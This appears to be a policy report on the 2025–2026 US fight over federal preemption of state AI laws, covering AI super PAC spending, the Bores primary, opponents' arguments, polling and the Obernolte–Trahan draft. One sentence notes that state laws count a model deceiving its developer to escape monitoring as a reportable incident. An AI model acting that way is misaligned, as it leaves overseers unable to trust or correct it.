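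The next congressional elections were a year away in November 2025, but Leading the Future also had a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, for the fight in Congress. It ran ads about legislation and did not have to disclose its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. On November 24, six days after Trump's post, it started a $10 million campaign on television and online. Its executive director, Nathan Leamer, said the aim was "a uniform national approach to AI". The ads had little time to work, because negotiators released the defense bill without preemption 13 days later.

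Leamer's phrase does not specify whether federal rules would have to accompany preemption. The signatories of the January letter wanted Congress to override certain state laws temporarily and write a national framework later, while existing laws continued to apply. Bores objected that this was "a push to ban states from doing anything" while everyone waited for Congress. Leading the Future later emphasized federal protections more. In August 2026 Hunt told Pluribus News, in a story carried by the Arizona Capitol Times (2026), that the group wanted a national framework that "offers protections while fostering innovation".

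Press reports in late 2025 often described Leading the Future as a $100 million super PAC, using the group's own figure. Its January 2026 filings showed that it had raised about half that, $50.8 million, and had $49.6 million in the bank, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had given $12.5 million each. The larger figure may have included pledges, or money for the nonprofit, which would not appear in those filings. By April the group claimed more than $140 million for itself and its affiliates, as Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported.

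During the defense bill talks, members of Congress faced a group that had announced a large budget but had no track record in elections. It had named one target, Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan.

### The rival network and the Bores race

Part of the AI industry was on the other side. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who also heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, founded a rival network called Public First and planned to spend $50 million on candidates of both parties who favored AI regulation. It was structured similarly, with three super PACs and a nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in early 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. In the second quarter, the nonprofit gave nearly $10 million to the super PAC that was spending heavily for Bores.

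Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found in federal records that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores's race. Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million against him. Estimates for the other side depend on which groups are counted. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives about $15 million for Public First, and Rogelberg gives $19 million for all pro-safety groups.

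Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23 to Micah Lasher, a fellow assemblyman who won with 39% of the vote. Leading the Future had wanted Bores to lose, but Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. On election night he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that favors AI safety laws, argued that the attacks had backfired. He said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash carried him "to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Calvin also noted that Leading the Future did not celebrate the result. Asked about it, Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails", according to Axios' *AI money finds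 resistance on the campaign trail*.

Calvin is probably right that the attacks made Bores famous, but Bores also had at least $15 million spent in his support, so backlash can't explain all of his rise. It is also unclear whether Leading the Future caused his defeat, because Lasher was the favorite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. The pro-safety groups outspent their rivals by about two to one and still failed to elect their candidate. The race offered a mixed lesson to state legislators thinking of sponsoring an AI bill, since the industry might spend millions against them but pro-safety groups might spend more to support them.

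### The November midterms

Leading the Future was in trouble before the general election. It reported no new donations for the third quarter, and Brockman had withdrawn a planned $25 million gift after OpenAI staff objected (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). By mid-October, the group and its affiliates had spent $28.4 million on the elections, far less than they had advertised.

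The AI super PACs then mostly avoided close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The biggest exception was South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the election.

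Democrats won both houses of Congress that night. Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the pro-safety groups "won big" and that members of Congress would now fear the industry's money less. The claim about fear is easier to accept than the claim that the groups won big. According to a Fortune tally that Stan cites, most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost, which suggests that party mattered more than AI money. Hashim himself thought that AI had not decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a pre-election New York Times/Siena poll in which less than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centers as their most important issue.

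The results are also poor evidence of what voters think about preemption, because the ads often avoided the subject. The Texas Tribune (2026) described one that a Leading the Future affiliate ran for Chris Gober, a Republican congressional candidate in Texas. The ad called him a "MAGA warrior" and referred to technology investment to "defeat China", but did not explicitly mention AI.

AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't* (White, 2026) gives a larger figure of $250 million, which includes about $170 million from the crypto industry. Fairshake, the model for Leading the Future, also did badly on election night, when Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio despite the $64 million the crypto industry had spent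 against him. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future finished the cycle with just over $20 million in the bank.

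## The opponents, and the narrower proposals of 2026

In the weeks after Scalise announced the plan, governors, attorneys general, state legislators and members of Congress from both parties opposed it. Some would have opposed any federal law that overrode stricter state rules, while others objected mainly because Congress was offering no rules of its own. Supporters of preemption spent much of 2026 trying to win over the second group.

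### States' rights and distrust of Big Tech

Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, objected on the day Trump endorsed the plan. StateScoop reported that he called taking AI regulation away from the states "a subsidy to Big Tech". He said it would stop states from acting against online censorship, apps that prey on children, and data centers' demands on power and water. On December 4 he proposed his own "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights" for Florida, with limits on deepfakes and rules for chatbots and data centers.

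Senator Josh Hawley made a similar case in an interview published in The Washington Stand's *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA* (2025). He granted that some state had probably passed a "crazy regulation", but said federalism exists to let states try different things. He credited mostly Republican states with protecting children online. He also said big technology companies were driving the push for preemption and would spend any amount on it.

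Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, argued for a narrower role for the states. He told technology executives on December 2 that government should not direct how companies develop AI, according to KPCW's *‘States must act’* (2025). But he said it was the government's business if a company used its tools to give his child "a sexualized chat bot".

Cox's distinction matters because the best reply to the states' rights argument applies mainly to rules on development. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law argued in an op-ed summarized by the Washington Examiner that a state's laws should end at its borders. Developers cannot realistically train a separate model for each state, so a California rule on training also affects people in Florida, who have no vote in California. The reply is much weaker against rules on use, since a company can often change what a chatbot does for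 users in one state.

Neither governor ruled out a federal law. DeSantis wrote on December 8 that Congress could "theoretically" preempt the states, but complained that it had offered no coherent scheme and only wanted to block them. Cox said he would "much prefer" a Congress that could pass a bill, but that states had to act because it could not.

### Child safety and consumer protection

On November 25, a group of 36 attorneys general asked congressional leaders to reject a moratorium. They came from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*. Louisiana's attorney general signed, although Scalise and Johnson both represent that state.

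The attorneys general described AI-assisted scams, chatbots that engage children in "highly inappropriate ways", and "delusional generative AI outputs" that endanger mental health, as JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) reported. They listed state laws already in force against such harms, including laws on explicit deepfakes, deceptive political content, spam calls and software that landlords use to set rents. Some of those laws might have survived under exemptions like those Cruz and Blackburn had negotiated in the summer, but the attorneys general could not check because no one had published the proposed text.

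State legislators sent their own letter on Monday, November 24. Americans for Responsible Innovation said more than 290 had signed, but MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* gives party totals that add up to 280: 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent, from 43 states. The Republican share matters more than the exact total. The signers were defending laws that they or their colleagues had written, and 12 of them were Republicans from Utah.

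### No federal rules in place of the state ones

Representative Doris Matsui of California and 80 other House Democrats wrote to congressional leaders on November 26, objecting to blocking state laws when there were "no meaningful federal protections in place" (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). They praised California's SB 53 partly because it could fit into a later federal framework, and noted that Anthropic had endorsed it and OpenAI and Meta had spoken well of it. The signers included Lori Trahan, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, who all wrote federal AI bills in 2026.

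The Congressional Progressive Caucus, which represents the left of the House Democrats, surveyed its members and adopted a formal position against preemption by a supermajority, warning of an "unnecessary regulatory vacuum". Third Way, a centrist group, also opposed the Republican proposals, though it agreed with Trump that the country needed one federal standard for AI development. Its technology director said in *Statement on Republican Efforts to Block State AI Laws* (2025) that the proposals had "missed the mark".

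Congress could in principle meet this objection by writing good federal rules, but that would not satisfy Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. In a letter of November 21, he insisted that any federal AI law be "a floor, not a ceiling", leaving states free to go further (California Attorney General, 2025).

### Keeping AI out of the defense bill

Bonta also urged the leaders to "focus on the national defense" and the welfare of service members. In *House GOP Attempts to Slip AI Preemption Into the NDAA*, the consumer group Public Citizen called the NDAA "wholly distinct from tech regulation." This argument was useful because a member of Congress could accept it without taking a position on AI. Rogers's complaint about the missing committee agreement was similar.

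For most of the outside groups, though, the choice of bill was secondary. The digital rights group EFF told Congress it would have the same concerns about preemption in a separate bill or an executive order. Bonta's demand for a floor would also have applied to any bill.

Markey and Warren, who were ready to oppose the whole defense bill over the moratorium, raised broader concerns than the attorneys general had. They warned that states could lose the power to slow the rise in electricity prices, limit environmental damage from data centers and protect workers from dangerous workplace technology.

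### The uncertain case of Sarah Huckabee Sanders

Press accounts that autumn often listed Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas, alongside DeSantis. In June 2025 she had led a group of 17 Republican governors against the first moratorium, according to the Office of the Arkansas Governor's *Sanders Leads Republican Governors to Call on Congress to Remove AI Regulatory*. On November 20 Axios still expected her to be a "tough sell".

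When a reporter asked about the new attempt, her office answered that she supported Trump's leadership on "American AI dominance" and looked forward to working with his administration to beat China and protect Americans. Adams printed the reply on December 2. Her office did not endorse preemption, but it also did not defend state authority, which had been her whole argument in June. The Washington Stand still counted her as an opponent two days later.

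Like her, other Republicans probably found it harder to object once Trump had publicly asked for the measure. Slightly fewer attorneys general also opposed it than had opposed the summer version, when there were 40 by the count in Matsui's letter.

### What the polls measured

Both sides commissioned polls in November 2025, and the results depended heavily on the question. The Institute for Family Studies, which opposed preemption, worked with the polling firm YouGov to ask voters whether they supported or opposed using "a military spending bill" to stop states from regulating AI. *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3 to 1* reports that 57% were opposed and 19% in favor. The institute had found the same margin in a June YouGov survey of 763 people who had voted in 2024, reported in Toscano and Bailey's *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3 to 1 Margin*. The November question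 combined two things a voter might dislike, overriding the states and using a military bill to do it.

TechNet, a technology industry group, surveyed 1,978 registered voters from November 22 to 24, and 75% wanted "a single national AI development policy" (*National Tracking Poll*, 2025). A voter could want that policy and still oppose a ban on state AI laws before Congress had adopted one.

On November 26, YouGov also asked 14,928 adults a plainer question of its own, whether they supported or opposed the federal government stopping states from making their own AI laws (*Would you support or oppose the federal government blocking states from passing*, 2025). If the published shares follow YouGov's usual order, from strong support to strong opposition and then "not sure", 34% were in favor, 36% were opposed and 30% were not sure. That result is far closer than the one from the institute's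 poll, which YouGov conducted the same month. This poll covered all adults rather than voters, which may explain some of the difference, but the wording probably explains more.

Matsui's letter cited a Gallup finding that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security, but that finding did not show whether they wanted federal or state rules. In a later survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* from February and March 2026, 52% of 1,330 adults wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, 15% wanted the states to, and 33% were unsure. In the same survey, 65% thought government had done too little to regulate AI. These answers weigh against a moratorium without federal rules, but they do not show public demand for state control.

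### The proposals of 2026 compared with the moratorium

The proposals that followed were all narrower than the House's 2025 moratorium, or came with something in exchange.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | For how long | Federal rules in their place |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Most laws regulating AI, with narrow exceptions | 10 years (5 in the later Senate compromise) | None |
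| White House framework, as Trump's December 2025 order defined it | Laws that conflict with Trump's AI policy, but not those on child safety, most data center matters or a state's own use of AI | No end date in the order | A "minimally burdensome" national standard |
| Blackburn's talks with the White House, June 2026 | Some AI laws, not publicly specified | Not public | Laws on children's online safety, digital copies of people and age verification |
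| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models | 3 years | Published safety plans, incident reports and outside audits |
| SAFE AI, MONITOR and revised FRONTIER bills, late 2026 | None that are stronger than the federal rules | – | A regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models |

The White House framework of 2026 followed from the December order. Trump had answered some of the objections from the attorneys general and Hawley by exempting child safety laws, and he had promised a federal standard, which the House moratorium lacked. But a "minimally burdensome" standard was unlikely to satisfy Democrats who wanted federal protections at least as strong as SB 53, and the order put no time limit on preemption. In June, Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, concluded in *Compromise Necessary but Not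 Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

### Preemption in exchange for child safety law

In June 2026 the White House tried to get Congress to override some state AI laws in exchange for supporting technology bills that members wanted, according to Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws*. Marsha Blackburn, whose amendment had removed the moratorium a year earlier, led the talks on the Senate side.

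Her office named three parts of the package:

- The Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act, which would give online platforms a legal duty of care toward minors.
- The NO FAKES Act, which would protect people's voices and likenesses from unauthorized digital copies.
- Age verification requirements.

Her spokesperson said the deal was not "blanket pre-emption". This was consistent with her position in July 2025, when she wanted federal protections to come first. She was also running for governor of Tennessee, and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*, thought a legislative victory and Trump's endorsement would both help her in that race.

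The White House invited conservative family groups to one set of meetings and companies including Apple, Meta and Google to another. It would not tell reporters which bills it supported. Zweifel-Keegan saw several obstacles. The House preferred parental controls to a duty of care, Blackburn and Cruz were still on bad terms after their 2025 deal collapsed, and Thune warned that many senators worried about trampling on states' rights. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, favored acting on AI but saw little time to do so before the elections.

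The trade also had a weakness that better relations could not fix. If preemption covered SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, a federal law on children's safety would not replace them. It would address Blackburn's objection, but Matsui's would still apply to catastrophic risk. The talks do not appear to have produced an agreed text.

### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, joined two more members from each party in releasing a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. States would have kept their laws on how people and companies use AI, along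 with general laws such as those on consumer protection. Cox had made a similar distinction in December.

This was less of a reversal for Trahan than it looked, because the Matsui letter she had signed opposed blocking state laws without a federal alternative, and her draft included an alternative. It would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risk and to hire licensed outside auditors to check their compliance twice a year. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Her office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would also have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data.

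The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that the federal rules were stricter than the state laws in some respects and looser in others. The draft would have required audits twice a year, and California's SB 53 has no equivalent. But developers would have had 15 days to report most serious incidents, as in California, instead of the 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow. The draft's definition of such an incident also left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which the state laws include.

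The main legal problem was what counted as "development". The Future of Privacy Forum judged the clause far narrower than the 2025 moratorium, but noted that many state laws do not separate building a model from using it. A state could probably still have regulated how a company offers a chatbot to teenagers. But if the state had required the company to train or test the model differently before release, a court might have treated that as regulating development.

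This helps explain why Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, described the same clause as "sweeping preemption". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress fixed the preemption. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that it turned the existing floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts against Trahan's position.

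The time limit was a real concession, since a state would have regained its powers after three years instead of ten. The powers of the federal center that licensed the auditors would also have expired three years after enactment, so Congress would have had to decide on the preemption and the center together.

NetChoice, a trade group, supported the effort in general but called the audits "aggressive" and worried about developers' trade secrets. Labor groups objected too, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reported polls from the two sponsors' districts in which wide majorities opposed weakening state AI laws. The group opposed the draft and had paid for the polls, so they deserve the same caution as the ones from November.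 That summer Obernolte and Trahan introduced the audit and transparency rules as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

### The next defense bill and the bills of late 2026

Congress was meanwhile working on the NDAA for fiscal year 2027. In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the version passed by the full House with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. No public campaign like Scalise's seems to have formed around that bill. But the 2025 attempt began only in the final negotiations, so a similar attempt could still follow the autumn versions.

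By December 4, 2026, the three leading bills on frontier AI all left stronger state laws alone. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, but they differ in how much they would require:

- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from Beyer, Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.
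- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **The revised FRONTIER Act**, from Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards. Leaving state laws in force therefore matters most here, because states could set the standards that Congress had not.

These bills would give Bonta the federal floor he had asked for a year earlier. They are weak evidence that Republicans had given up on preemption, because Democrats wrote or co-wrote all three and Maloy was the only Republican behind any of them. Obernolte had co-led the original FRONTIER Act but had not joined the revised one, though Trahan said they were still talking. The privacy group EPIC was still contesting federal attempts at preemption in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency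 Can Erase State AI* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but any bill they pass will need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.
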